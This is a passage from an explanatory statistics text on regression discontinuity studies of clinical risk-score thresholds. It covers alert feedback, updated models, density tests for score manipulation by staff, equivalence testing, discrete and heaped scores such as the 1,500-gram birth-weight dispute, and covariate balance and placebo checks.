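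Under the formula, there is no bias if the density has no jump. If it does and the outcome is binary, the bias cannot exceed the relative jump $J/f_+$. Second scores that fall by 0.5 produce a relative jump of 20%, so the bias is at most 20 percentage points. That limit is too loose to be very useful, but a clinician may be able to say that the added patients' risk differs from the others' by at most 10 percentage points, which lowers the limit to 2 percentage points.

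A study's estimate of the jump is uncertain, so the calculation should use whichever end of the confidence interval is further from zero. A test that finds no significant jump does not rule one out. In the Stanford study, only about 350 patients in the band were above the threshold, and a test on so few patients could easily miss a jump of 20%.

Gallo and colleagues expected that alerts which lowered later scores would bias their result towards no effect. The model broadly supports this, except that the bias can push the estimate past zero. If a study found a benefit, such alerts would mean that the real benefit was larger. Alerts that raised later scores could exaggerate the benefit, but only slightly in Hait's example, by less than half a point at worst. Feedback from alerts to later scores therefore seems unlikely to explain a 10-point reduction, although the model is crude, with two scores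 per patient where a real stay has hundreds.

The Stanford researchers stopped counting a patient's scores at an emergency, which adds a complication that the model omits. Suppose a patient scores 66 and an alert prevents a transfer to intensive care. The patient stays on the ward and may later score 74, leaving the group near the threshold. If the alert fails to prevent the transfer, the patient's highest score remains 66. Losing some of the successes from the group near the threshold would make the alert look less effective than it is.

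### When upward and downward shifts cancel

The last row of the table shows the most difficult case for a researcher. Among patients whose first score is just above the threshold, alerts that lower later scores keep 250 extra patients in the group, with an average risk of 50%. Alerts that raise later scores remove 250 patients from it, with an average risk of 30%. There are still 1,000 patients on each side, so a density test would not detect the problem. But the estimate is 5 percentage points too high, so an alert with no effect would appear to raise the risk of an emergency by that amount.

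Hait has not shown that such exact cancellation occurs in any hospital. But scores could plausibly move in both directions, particularly with machine-learning models that use the whole health record. Treatment after an alert may lower the score, while extra tests and more frequent measurements may raise it. One study that Hait cites found that the presence and timing of laboratory orders predict survival, apart from the test results.

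The usual improvements to a regression discontinuity analysis do not remove this bias. In simulations of the balanced case, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 81.5% of the time with 20,000 patients but only 32.5% of the time with 200,000, because the larger sample narrowed the intervals around a biased estimate. Using a narrower band of scores made the estimates noisier but did not change their average. Adjusting for patients' other characteristics with machine learning had the same effect as a larger sample.

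Without more information, a valid range for the effect can be very wide. Hait shows how to calculate one by assuming a limit on the total movement in both directions and a range for patients' untreated risk. With the correct values for the balanced example, the range runs from a 9-point reduction to an 11-point increase. It contains the true effect but does not show whether the alert helps.

### Using the first score

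Researchers can instead compare patients by their first score, which no alert can have affected. Some patients whose first score is just below the threshold will trigger an alert later, so the design is fuzzy, and researchers divide the jump in the outcome by the jump in the proportion who ever had an alert.

In Hait's example, patients whose first score is close to zero have an average risk of 40% without an alert. Those just above zero all receive an alert, which lowers their average risk to 36%. Half of those just below receive one after their second score, so their average risk is 38%. Average risk is therefore 2 points lower just above zero, and the proportion alerted is 50 points higher. Dividing −2 points by 0.5 gives an estimated effect of −4 points. In simulations with 20,000 patients, the estimate averaged −3.9 points regardless of how the alerts affected later scores.

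This works under conditions that may not hold in a hospital. Early and late alerts must have the same effect. If early alerts help more, the estimate mixes the benefit of getting an alert with the benefit of getting it sooner. Scoring just above the threshold the first time must also affect the outcome only through the alert.

The estimate is also less precise. In the simulations, its standard error was about twice that of the analysis by highest score, so a study would need about four times as many patients for the same precision. The problem is worse when scores arrive every 15 minutes, because a patient who starts at 64.9 may well reach 65 within the hour. Nearly everyone close to the threshold then gets an alert, and there is little difference to measure. Few patients are likely to have a first score near 65, since only 771 of the 9,896 in the Stanford study's full table ever reached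 65.

Hait suggests reporting any analysis that uses the highest score alongside one that uses the first score or the score at the first possible alert. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, feedback is one possible reason, but a benefit from earlier alerts could also cause the difference. Similar results do not rule out feedback, because the bias it causes is sometimes small.

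### When the model or the threshold changes

Updating the model or its threshold creates a different dependence, in which one patient's data affect another patient's score. The statin clinic might recalibrate its model every year so that predicted risks match its patients' heart attack rates. If an early patient with a low predicted risk has a heart attack, the next version may give similar patients higher scores, and one of them may then qualify for a statin.

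This is a form of interference, in which what happens to one patient changes another's treatment. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues developed a method for this situation. It assumes that earlier patients can affect a later patient's score and treatment, but not what that patient's outcome would be with or without treatment.

If a risk model is updated between January and June, a patient who scored 10.4% in January may have quite different characteristics from one who scored 10.4% in June. A researcher who pools them is mixing different kinds of patient, and the treatment effect at a given score can depend on when the patient arrived.

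The solution is to calculate each patient's counterfactual risks, the scores the patient would have received at other points in the sequence. Suppose the clinic updates its model once, and the man of 60 would score 9.2% under the old version and 10.4% under the new one. He was offered a statin only if he came after the update. If he came after it, a man with the same two scores who came before it is a good comparison, and vice versa, because their order of arrival determined who was treated.

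The method needs two assumptions. First, average outcomes with and without treatment must change smoothly as the whole list of counterfactual risks changes, which extends the ordinary continuity condition. Second, the researcher must be able to calculate those risks, which requires a saved copy of every version of the model and every threshold. An early patient's data may have helped to produce later versions of the model. Those versions would have been slightly different if the patient had arrived later, so the saved copies give only approximate scores. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues treat one patient's influence on the model as negligible. They advise clinics not to update too early or too often, partly because a single patient could otherwise have a large influence.

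The calculation then has the following steps:

1. Score every patient so far with every version of the model and threshold. Most of these scores are nearly the same, so a standard technique, principal component analysis, condenses the differences between them into a few numbers per patient.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the patient's score under the current version and from those few numbers, with separate curves for treated and untreated patients.
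3. Use the regression to predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment, and average the difference over patients whose current score is close to the threshold.

This depends more on the regression being correct than an ordinary threshold study does, because the curves for treated and untreated patients use data from people far from the threshold as well as near it.

### How well the method recovers a known effect

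Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients, using characteristics from a US health survey and the Pooled Cohort Equations, the formula used in the earlier blood pressure example. In the programme described earlier, whose threshold rose to about 18% to hold referrals at 30%, a referral at the final threshold raised the probability of attending a preventive care visit by an estimated .240 (95% interval .193 to .288). The true effect was .247.

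The results were worse when the model itself changed. The true effect on cardiovascular events was .090. The estimate was .132 (.039 to .225) with regular recalibration and .128 after a revision that removed race and gender from the model. Both intervals contained the true value, but both estimates were more than 40% too high.

Each of these figures comes from one simulated group of 3,000 patients. Over 2,000 repetitions, the method had less bias and a smaller average error than four alternatives, including a plain comparison of treated and untreated patients. None of the four was an ordinary regression discontinuity analysis, so the simulations do not show how much the method improves on one. The simulated outcomes also followed a smooth formula based on each patient's original score, which suits the method because it fits smooth curves.

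### If staff manipulate scores in an updated system

The method assumes that nobody manipulates the inputs, and the simulations included no manipulation. The discussion below is inferred from how the updates work.

When a programme adjusts its threshold to fit a fixed capacity, every patient whom staff move into the programme displaces another, much as on a transplant waiting list. For example, a programme might accept 300 of every 1,000 patients at a threshold of 18%, with about 25 patients in each percentage point just above the threshold. If staff falsely record 20 lower-scoring patients as smokers, which takes their scores well above 18%, 320 patients qualify. The next updates then raise the threshold to about 18.8% to bring the number back to 300, and the 20 patients with accurate scores between 18% and 18.8% lose their places.

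Small changes to blood pressure would work differently. Patients whose scores staff had raised to 18.1% would be among the first to fall below the threshold when it rose. If staff then aimed for the new threshold, it would rise again, and this could continue until staff no longer found the effort worthwhile.

Manipulated inputs would also affect recalibration. The man of 60 scores 9.2% as a non-smoker and 14.5% as a smoker. Suppose 1,000 men like him are recorded as smokers, but 100 of them do not smoke, and the scores are otherwise accurate. Leaving aside the effect of statins, the group's average risk is 14.0%. A clinic that re-estimated the weight on smoking from these records would give the real smokers a score of 14.0% instead of 14.5%. Some patients with accurate records who had scored just above the threshold could then lose treatment.

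A clinic might instead set its threshold where the estimated benefit reaches a target. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues simulated such a rule, and the threshold settled at .274 when the ideal was .305. If staff raised the scores of especially sick patients, a drug could look less effective than it is. Where benefit grows with risk, the threshold would then rise, and some patients whose benefit would meet the target would not get the drug.

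Manipulation would also undermine the estimate, because the counterfactual risks would be wrong. Suppose the threshold was 10% in spring and 12% in autumn. Patients who scored 10.1% received treatment in spring but not in autumn, and the method can use this difference. But the spring patients may include some whose recorded blood pressure staff raised to get them over 10%, and the autumn patients would not. As in *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs*, the score depends on the threshold in force. Saving a copy of every model would not solve this, because the researcher would still not know what blood pressure the nurse would have recorded under a different threshold.

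## Testing for a jump in the number of patients at the threshold

When staff raise scores to get patients over 10%, the clinic's records will show too few patients just below the threshold, too many just above it, or both. A researcher can look for this pattern before looking at any outcomes. The check requires only the scores, so, as McCrary notes, it is possible in every regression discontinuity study. Researchers call it a density test because it compares the density of scores (the number of patients per unit of score, as a share of all patients) on the two sides of the threshold.

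If no one can precisely control the risk scores, roughly equal numbers of patients should score just above and just below the threshold. An abrupt change in the number of patients at the threshold therefore makes a study less credible, according to the textbook *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019).

### The histogram

The researcher should begin by plotting a histogram of patients' scores. Suppose the clinic's latent scores are evenly spread, with 100 patients in every tenth of a percentage point. As in an earlier example, one patient in five has a clinician willing to raise the score, the most these clinicians would add varies from 0 to 0.8 percentage points, and every raised score ends up between 10% and 10.1%. Staff then raise the scores of 80 patients. How clearly these patients show up in the histogram depends on the width of its bars.

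| Width of each bar | Patients in the bar just below 10% | Patients in the bar just above | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 81 | 180 | 2.22 |
| 0.8 points | 720 | 880 | 1.22 |
| 2 points | 1,920 | 2,080 | 1.08 |

The manipulation is almost invisible if a bar straddles the threshold. Between 9.5% and 10.5% there would be 1,011 patients instead of 1,000, because most of those who moved only went from one half of the bar to the other. One bar should therefore end at 10% and the next should start there. Very narrow bars are noisy, because a bar with 100 expected patients will often have 90 or 110 by chance.

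The gap below the threshold deserves as much attention as the pile above it, because patients falsely recorded as smokers leave only the gap.

### McCrary's test

With a histogram, readers must judge by eye whether a jump is larger than chance would produce. McCrary's test quantifies this in four steps.

1. Sort the scores into narrow bins, none of which contains scores from both sides of the threshold. McCrary suggests a width of $2\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $n$ the number of patients. With 10,000 patients and a standard deviation of 6 points, each bin is 0.12 points wide.
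2. Treat each bin as one observation, with its midpoint on the horizontal axis and its height (the share of patients in it, divided by its width) on the vertical. Fit a straight line to the bins below the threshold and another to the bins above, using only bins within a bandwidth $h$. The weight on each bin falls steadily from 1 at the threshold to 0 at distance $h$. The heights at which the two lines reach the threshold are the estimated densities, $\hat f_-$ and $\hat f_+$.
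3. Take the difference in logarithms, $\hat\theta=\ln\hat f_+-\ln\hat f_-$, which is zero if there is no jump.
4. Divide $\hat\theta$ by its standard error,

$$\text{SE}(\hat\theta)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{nh}\cdot\frac{24}{5}\left(\frac{1}{\hat f_+}+\frac{1}{\hat f_-}\right)},$$

and conclude that there is a jump if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

The lines are needed because the number of patients usually changes with the score even without manipulation. Most populations have fewer patients at 12% than at 8%, and comparing raw counts would make this gradual decline look like a jump.

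McCrary shows that the bin width hardly matters if the bandwidth is more than about ten times the bin width. The bandwidth matters a great deal, because a wide one biases the estimated jump, just as it biases the estimated treatment effect. He gives an automatic rule for choosing it and suggests halving the result to reduce this bias, but thinks it is best to try several bandwidths while looking at the histogram. In both of his examples he chose a much narrower bandwidth than the automatic one, so readers of a published density test should ask how the result changes with the bandwidth.

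His examples come from politics. He first took 16,917 elections to the US House of Representatives between 1900 and 1990 and tested for a jump in the number of elections at the point where the Democratic candidate's margin changes from a loss to a win. The estimate was −0.060 with a standard error of 0.108, so he found no sign of a jump. He then tested 35,052 votes taken inside the House between 1857 and 2004. Members know how their colleagues vote and can trade favours, so he expected the winning side to arrange narrow victories. The estimate was 0.521 with a standard error of 0.079, a jump of 68%. Bills passed by one or two votes 2.6 times as often as they failed by one or two.

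In simulated samples of 1,000 people with no jump at the threshold, the test wrongly reported a jump in 4% to 7% of samples, close to the intended 5%.

### Smoothing the running total

Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018), in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators*, offer a version that needs no bins. It starts from $\hat F(x)$, the share of patients who score $x$ or less. Plotted against the score, this share rises from 0 to 1 in small steps, one for each patient, and it rises fastest where patients are most common. The density at a score is how steeply the share rises there.

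On each side of the threshold the method fits a curve to the running total,

$$\hat F(x_i)\approx a+f\,(x_i-c)+g\,(x_i-c)^2,$$

and the coefficient $f$ is the estimated density at $c$. As before, only patients within a bandwidth count. The bandwidth is the only setting the researcher has to choose, and the software can choose it from the data.

The test statistic is the difference between the two densities divided by its standard error, whereas McCrary's uses the difference in their logarithms. Both are used to test whether the density jumps at the threshold, but the difference in logarithms is easier to interpret because it converts directly into a percentage jump.

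The software described in *Manipulation testing based on density discontinuity* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, 2018) also has a "restricted" option, which assumes that the curves on the two sides differ at the threshold only in their steepness. This option is better at finding a jump if the assumption is true, but for a clinic it probably isn't. In the example above, the shortage grows from nothing at 9.2% to a fifth of patients at 10%, and nothing similar happens on the other side. The curves therefore bend differently, which makes the unrestricted version safer.

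Both methods test the rule that offers treatment, whether or not patients accept it. Overrides therefore do not affect them.

### A version that needs only two counts

If the density is nearly flat close to the threshold, a researcher can replace the fitted lines with the number of patients in a narrow band on each side, $N_-$ and $N_+$. Then

$$\hat\theta=\ln\frac{N_+}{N_-},\qquad \text{SE}(\hat\theta)\approx\sqrt{\frac1{N_-}+\frac1{N_+}}.$$

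After staff moved 250 patients to just above 10%, the clinic had 1,000 patients below and 1,250 above. The log ratio of these counts is 0.223, with a standard error of 0.042. It is therefore 5.3 standard errors above zero, which would almost never happen by chance.

The same manipulation at a clinic about a tenth of the size might put 125 patients just below the threshold and 156 just above it. The log ratio is 0.222, nearly the same as before, but the standard error is 0.120. The test statistic is therefore 1.85, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. About one patient in five just above the threshold has a manipulated score, as in the large clinic, and the estimated effect of the statin is just as wrong.

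*Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics* (2018) proposes a formal test based on the same intuition. The test takes the patients closest to the threshold, whichever side they are on, and checks whether about half are above it.

Counts look more powerful than they are, because they assume the slope away. If the density is flat, about $nh\hat f_+$ patients lie within the bandwidth above the threshold, and McCrary's standard error becomes

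$$\sqrt{4.8\left(\frac1{N_-}+\frac1{N_+}\right)},$$

which is 2.2 times the standard error from the counts. If the clinics' bands were McCrary's bandwidth, his test would give 2.4 for the large clinic and 0.84 for the small one. Allowing the number of patients to rise or fall with the score costs as much precision as throwing away four-fifths of the patients. A wider bandwidth recovers some of this, at the risk of bias.

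### Showing that a jump is small

The small clinic's researcher might truthfully write that a density test "found no evidence of manipulation", but many readers would take this to mean that there was no manipulation. Hartman (2020), in *Equivalence Testing for Regression Discontinuity Designs*, objects that these studies often have few observations near the threshold, so their tests can miss a large jump. In an ordinary test, the researcher assumes that there is no jump and rejects that assumption only if the data provide strong evidence against it. A researcher who wants to believe in the study therefore benefits from having little data, and the owner of the large clinic's records could pass the density test by deleting nine patients in ten.

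An equivalence test assumes that the jump at the threshold is large enough to matter, and rejects that assumption only if the data show otherwise. The researcher first decides which jumps are too small to matter, say those with a ratio of densities between $1/\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and then runs two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the ratio is at least $\epsilon$, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is at most $1/\epsilon$. The tests reject both hypotheses at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the ratio lies between $1/\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.

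For the small clinic, the interval on the log scale is $0.222\pm1.645\times0.120$, which converts to a ratio of about 1.02 to 1.52. The data are therefore compatible with anywhere from 2% to 52% more patients above the threshold than below. Because this range includes a 50% jump, the clinic fails even a very lenient equivalence test, although it passed the ordinary test.

Hartman recommends that researchers report the interval and let readers judge it, because the test's result depends heavily on the range of jumps chosen as negligible. Economist Jack Fitzgerald, who developed an equivalence test from McCrary's estimate, recommends asking independent experts how large a jump they would consider negligible, because someone who sets the limit after seeing the data can always set it high enough to pass the test.

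The limit should reflect how much bias a jump could cause. A 50% jump means that a third of the patients just above the threshold may have manipulated scores. If their risk differs from everyone else's by 5 percentage points, the bias is 1.7 points, compared with a true effect of 2 points. The large clinic's 90% interval, 1.17 to 1.34, is well within a limit of 1.5, yet moving 250 patients with an untreated risk of 15% halved the estimated effect.

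Suppose the researcher can accept a bias of half a percentage point and thinks the difference in risk is at most 5 points. Then at most 10% of the patients just above the threshold may be manipulated, a ratio of 1/0.9, or 1.11. With the simple counts, a clinic with no jump needs about 1,540 patients on each side to have an 80% chance of showing that its ratio is within that limit. For a limit of 1.5, it needs about 105. Tests that allow for a slope need several times as many patients for either limit.

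### How published studies perform

Fitzgerald (2025), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, ran 45 equivalence tests on data from 36 published studies. In over 44% of them, the test could not rule out a 50% jump at the threshold. That share falls below 5% only if one accepts a jump of 350% as negligible.

Ordinary tests misclassified many of these cases. Fitzgerald reports that 17.7% of the jumps were statistically significant even though the data showed they were smaller than 50%. Another 26.6% were not significant, but the data could not show that they were smaller than 50%. This second group, about 12 of the 45, would mislead a reader who takes a non-significant result as reassurance.

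A study can fail an equivalence test simply because it is small, and half the datasets had fewer than about 1,450 observations in total, so these figures do not show that 44% of the studies suffered from manipulation. The failure rate also depends on the method, ranging in the 2025 results from 44% with McCrary's estimator to 75%.

An earlier version, Fitzgerald (2024), also estimated that the average jump was equivalent to 26%. This average ignores the direction of each jump, so a chance drop counts as much as a rise, and the result would be above zero even without any manipulation. The median of the 45 log ratios, with their signs, was 0.028, or a rise of about 3%. Fitzgerald had a fair reason to ignore direction, though, because averaging signed jumps across studies can cancel real upward manipulation in one place against real downward manipulation in another.

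All the data came from three political science journals, and 73% of the scores were vote shares. Nobody seems to have repeated this for clinical thresholds, where staff often have more control over the score than a candidate has over the vote.

### Scores with few possible values

The tests so far treat the score as continuous. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) argues that this assumption is hard to defend in most applications. Many clinical scores take only whole-number values, because the model awards whole points or the software stores whole percentages. The histogram then consists of isolated spikes, and the closest score below a 10% threshold is 9%. A test that assumes a smooth curve may report a jump at almost any value.

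Economist Brigham Frandsen's *Testing for Manipulation in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2016) introduces a test that uses only the number of patients at the threshold score and at the scores on either side of it. If the number of patients changes along a straight line, the count at the threshold should be the average of the other two, or a third of the total. The actual count will vary around that third by chance in a known way, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

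Suppose the clinic's software stores risk scores as whole percentages, and there are 500 patients at 9%, 620 at 10% and 480 at 11%. If the counts would follow a straight line without manipulation, we would expect a third of the 1,600 patients, or 533, to be at 10%, with a standard deviation of about 19. The actual count is 4.6 standard deviations higher. Real distributions are rarely straight, so the researcher chooses a number $k$, the largest proportion by which the middle count could differ from the average of its neighbours without manipulation. The expected share of patients at the middle score can then be as high as $(1+k)/(3+k)$.

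| Permitted curvature, $k$ | Highest expected count at 10% | Excess of the actual 620, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 533 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 568 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 600 | 1.0 |

The test's result depends on $k$, and the three counts give no information about what $k$ should be. Counts further from the threshold help because they show how curved the distribution usually is. For a points score such as CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which has only ten possible values, the counts may rise and fall so steeply that any realistic value of $k$ leaves the test with almost no power.

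Another test treats the patients at 9% and 10% as though a coin toss had decided which group they joined, and checks whether the split is close to even. The second part of *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) describes this approach as natural when a score has few values, although it requires the two groups to be alike. Patients at 9% and 10% differ by a full percentage point of risk, so the case for the approach is weaker here than in a narrow band of continuous scores.

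### Rounding and the 1,500-gram dispute

People may round a score when they record it, even if it could take any value. A dispute about newborn babies shows how much this can matter. Doctors class babies who weigh less than 1,500 grams as having "very low birth weight", and these babies tend to receive more intensive care. In *Estimating Marginal Returns to Medical Care*, Almond, Doyle and colleagues (2010) compared babies on either side of this threshold, using US birth records from 1983 to 2002. About 5.5% of babies just above 1,500 grams died within a year. Just below it, the death rate was about one percentage point lower, although lighter babies are normally at greater risk, and hospital costs were about $4,000 higher. The extra care seemed to save many lives at a reasonable price.

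Recorded birth weights pile up at multiples of 100 grams and at the gram equivalents of whole ounces. One pile is at exactly 1,500 grams, just outside the "very low" category. Barreca, Guldi and colleagues (2011) found in *Saving Babies?* that the babies in this pile died more often than babies slightly lighter or slightly heavier. Including these babies raised the death rate on the side without extra care, which made the extra care given below 1,500 grams look more effective than it was.

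Barreca and colleagues then repeated the analysis without the babies closest to 1,500 grams, an approach known as a "donut" because it leaves a hole around the threshold. Leaving out these few babies shrank the estimated benefit considerably. Almond and colleagues replied in *The Role of Hospital Heterogeneity in Measuring Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (2011), agreeing that the estimate fell but pointing out that it remained large. The benefit was concentrated in lower-quality hospitals, where it was similar with or without the babies near the threshold.

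The reply makes it harder to dismiss the original finding altogether, at least for those hospitals. But the first estimate of one percentage point was stated too confidently. It depends on babies with one particular recorded weight, and therefore on who rounds weights and why, which the records do not show.

The pile of birth weights recorded as 1,500 grams was probably not manipulation to obtain treatment, since anyone who wanted extra care for a baby would have recorded 1,490 grams instead. Rounding can bias an estimate even when nobody intends it, if the hospitals that round also have sicker patients. Barreca, Lindo and Waddell (2016) show in *Heaping-Induced Bias in Regression-Discontinuity Designs* that the usual checks are bad at detecting this. A density test with a moderate bandwidth may smooth a pile away, and one with a narrow bandwidth may also find a "jump" at 1,400 and 1,600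 grams. Plotting the average outcome at each recorded weight is more useful, because it shows whether outcomes at the round numbers differ from those at neighbouring weights.

Rounding the inputs to a risk score can leave gaps in the scores. Some nurses record blood pressure to the nearest 10 mmHg. The man of 60 in the earlier examples would then score 9.7% with a reading of 140 and 10.8% with a reading of 150, but nothing in between. Patients with different ages and cholesterol levels have gaps in different places, so the gaps mostly fill in at a large clinic, but they may not in a study of one age group. If the clinic's busiest branch rounds its readings and also has the sickest patients, the problem seen at 1,500 grams could arise at 10%.

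### When a smooth density settles the matter

With a large sample and finely recorded scores, a researcher might show convincingly that there is no jump. McCrary warns that the absence of a jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid study unless further assumptions hold. Ishihara and Sawada identified these assumptions. The main one is that manipulation is one-sided, meaning that people who manipulate scores precisely do so only to obtain treatment, never to avoid it.

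To see why this is enough, suppose that the latent scores have no jump. As before, $q$ is the share of patients who leave the group just below the threshold. Let $f^*(c)$ be the latent density at the threshold, and let $A$ be the density of manipulated patients who arrive just above. If nobody is moved down, and none of those who leave lands just below again, then

$$f(c^+)-f(c^-)=A+q\,f^*(c).$$

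When staff raised the blood pressure of 200 patients with risk scores just below 10%, there were 1,200 patients above the threshold and 800 below. The difference of 400 is the 200 patients added above plus the 200 missing below. Neither number can be negative, so if the difference is zero, nobody was moved across the threshold and the study is valid. Harmless manipulation, such as drinking coffee before a first reading, can go in either direction without affecting this argument because it adds equal numbers to both sides.

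The argument fails if some people use precise manipulation to avoid treatment, because the people who leave the upper side can offset those who leave the lower side. For example, if doctors move 100 sick patients above the threshold and 100 patients who dislike pills below it, the number on each side stays the same. The effects of alerts that push some later scores up and others down can cancel in the same way. Ishihara and Sawada give the example of votes on whether to form a trade union in a US company. The losing side can object and sometimes obtain a new election. Since either side may lose, narrow results disappear from both sides of 50%, and a density test may not detect the manipulation.

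McCrary proposed a different condition, that manipulation moves everyone's score in the same direction. Ishihara and Sawada show that this is neither necessary nor sufficient. To see why it is not sufficient, suppose that a clinic's staff falsely record 200 sick patients just below 10% as smokers to get them a statin. They also add diagnoses to 200 healthy patients just above 10%, because an insurer pays more for high scores. Every changed score goes up, and 800 patients remain on each side, so there is no jump, but the sick patients have gone from just below the threshold and the healthy patients from just above it.

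Whether the condition holds at the clinic depends on people's motives, which cannot be determined from the data. It is plausible if the treatment is an expensive drug that almost everyone eligible wants. It is less plausible for a daily statin, which some patients would rather not take. Someone who has already asked who would want each input to the score higher or lower has most of what they need to judge this.

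The result above is about the true densities, which a real study can only estimate. But if manipulation only ever favours treatment, the upper end of the interval still limits how much manipulation there can be. For the small clinic, the upper end is a ratio of 1.52, so at most about 34% of the patients just above the 10% threshold have manipulated scores. This does not show that the study is valid, but it limits how much manipulation could distort its estimate.

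### Jumps with innocent causes

A jump does not prove that a study is wrong either. If manipulation is unrelated to patients' outcomes, as with bonus points for randomly chosen students, the estimate can still be accurate. Ishihara and Sawada point out, however, that even random selection can cause some error. Suppose that the clinic re-measures a random 200 of the 1,000 patients just below 10%, along with many others who scored lower. The re-measured patients who now land near the threshold include people who started well below it. If 100 of them, with an untreated risk of 8%, land on each side, there are 900 patients below and 1,100 above. The re-measured patients make up a larger share of the group below, so the estimated effect is −1.96 points instead of −2, which is a tiny error.

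An Israeli rule requires schools to split a year group of 41 pupils into two classes, so one extra pupil halves the class size. Schools have a financial reason to want the extra class and hardly any reason to avoid it, so the density test should work well. Ishihara and Sawada cite two studies that found a jump in enrolment. One of them also found that the rule was unrelated to pupils' social background after adjustment for a few other characteristics, which suggests that the comparison may still be sound. After finding a jump, the natural next step is to compare patients' characteristics across the threshold.

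Clinics can also produce jumps without anyone changing a score:

- **The software rounds.** If the screen shows 9.6% as 10% and doctors act on what they see, the effective threshold is 9.5%. Any manipulation will appear there, and a test at 10% may find nothing.
- **Staff file some scores and not others.** A nurse may save every score that leads to a prescription and forget a fifth of the rest. This leaves 1,000 patients above and 800 below. If the forgotten patients are like the others, the estimate is still −2. If the nurse forgets mainly the healthy ones, it is biased.
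- **Another rule uses the same number.** A clinic may invite everybody whose last score was 10% or more for an annual review, so these patients appear in the records more often.
- **The dataset is enormous.** With a million patients on each side, a difference of 0.3% is statistically significant. Only the size of the jump can tell a researcher whether it matters.

To help separate these causes from manipulation, the researcher can run the same test at scores where treatment does not change, such as 7%, 8%, 12% and 13%. If jumps are as common there as at 10%, the cause probably has nothing to do with treatment. A single jump elsewhere means little, because about one test in 20 will be significant by chance.

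The researcher can also look at records from before the clinic adopted the threshold. In England, the statin threshold used to be 20%, so nobody had a reason then to push a score over 10%. Ishihara and Sawada suggest that such information about the latent scores could improve the test. Suppose that the clinic used to have 1,000 patients just below 10% and 1,100 just above, and that it now has 1,000 and 1,250. Dividing the current ratio of 1.25 by the old one of 1.1 gives a 14% jump that appeared with the new threshold. Its log is 0.128, with a standard error of 0.061 because both periods contribute uncertainty, and the test statistic falls from 5.3 to 2.1. The evidence of manipulation is much weaker than it first seemed, and it also depends on the clinic's patients and blood pressure monitors having stayed the same between the two periods.

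## Comparing patients and inputs on the two sides

A density test uses only the number of patients on each side of the threshold, so it can miss manipulation that swaps one kind of patient for another. Researchers therefore also compare patients on characteristics that predate the score, called covariates, such as sex or a past illness. The treatment cannot have changed these, so an abrupt difference at the threshold suggests that something else has sorted the patients. Covariates with no such difference are called "balanced".

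### Testing a characteristic for a jump

To test a covariate, the researcher repeats the main analysis with the covariate in place of the outcome. Cattaneo and colleagues advise choosing a new bandwidth for each covariate, because the best bandwidth for heart attacks may be a poor one for age. Even if some patients' treatment doesn't follow the threshold rule, the researcher should compare patients who scored above the threshold with those who scored below it, regardless of who took the drug.

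Researchers compared patients just below and just above the treatment threshold in the South African HIV programme on 18 characteristics, covering age, sex, clinic and date of testing. The smallest p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large by chance alone) was 0.07, for the share of patients who attended one particular clinic. Eighteen independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 73% of the time even if there were no real differences. Women made up 68% of patients just below the threshold and 73% just above it, which could also be chance. Even if women were 10 points likelier than men to stay in care, the difference in the share of women would change the estimated 14-point jump in retention by only half a point.

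The covariates most worth testing are those that predict the outcome, because the bias from an unbalanced covariate is roughly the jump in its prevalence at the threshold multiplied by the difference in outcome between people with and without it. Covariates that predict who could manipulate a score, such as owning a blood pressure monitor or having asked about statins before, are also useful. A covariate that predicts neither will look balanced even if staff manipulate scores.

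Suppose that 20% of the invented clinic's ordinary patients have a family history of heart disease, but 60% of the 250 patients whose scores staff raised do. Then 20% of patients just below the threshold have a family history, compared with 28% just above it. This difference is about 4.5 standard errors, so a balance test would easily detect it. At the small clinic from the previous section, with 125 patients just below the threshold and 156 just above, the same difference would be only 1.6 standard errors. Balance tests, like the density test, can therefore miss manipulation in small samples.

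Patients on the two sides can also differ even when their averages match. If staff raise the scores of the youngest and oldest patients, for example, the average age may not change. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) discusses a test by Canay and Kamat that compares a covariate's whole distribution among the patients closest to the threshold on each side. The test repeatedly shuffles the patients between the two groups to see how often chance produces a difference at least as large.

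*A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* warns that adjusting for an unbalanced covariate cannot in general restore a valid estimate when the two groups differ systematically at the threshold. The staff who favoured patients with a family history probably also favoured them for unrecorded reasons, which adjustment cannot account for. The method in *Generic Covariate Adjustment for Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) uses covariates to make estimates more precise and assumes that they are already balanced.

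### Why the score's own inputs are different

Blood pressure is an input to the risk score. If recorded pressure jumps at 10%, patients above 10% may actually have higher blood pressure, or staff may have recorded higher values for them. If staff raised the readings, other inputs such as age and cholesterol should drop at 10%, because a patient with an inflated reading reaches that score with a lower age or cholesterol than usual.

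Balance tests should therefore use earlier values, such as last year's blood pressure, rather than today's inputs. Today's inputs need separate checks, because comparing their averages is a weak way to detect manipulation. If the 250 manipulated patients have recorded pressures 5 mmHg higher than other patients at the same score, the average just above the threshold rises by only 1 mmHg.

### Placebo thresholds and placebo outcomes

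A placebo threshold is a score at which treatment does not change, such as 8% or 12% in the clinic. The researcher tests for a jump in the outcome there, using only patients on one side of the real threshold so that the treatment's effect cannot interfere. A jump suggests that the outcome does not vary smoothly with the score, or that the fitted lines are misleading. The test reveals little about manipulation at the real threshold of 10%, because nobody has a reason to push a score over 8%.

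Cattaneo and colleagues tested placebo thresholds of 300 and 400 in the HIV programme, where the real threshold was 350. The estimated jumps in retention were 3 points and zero, but the intervals ran from −14 to 21 points and from −16 to 18. These tests could therefore barely have distinguished no effect from one as large as the 14-point jump at the real threshold. Small estimates at placebo thresholds are reassuring only if the intervals are narrow enough to rule out an effect of that size.

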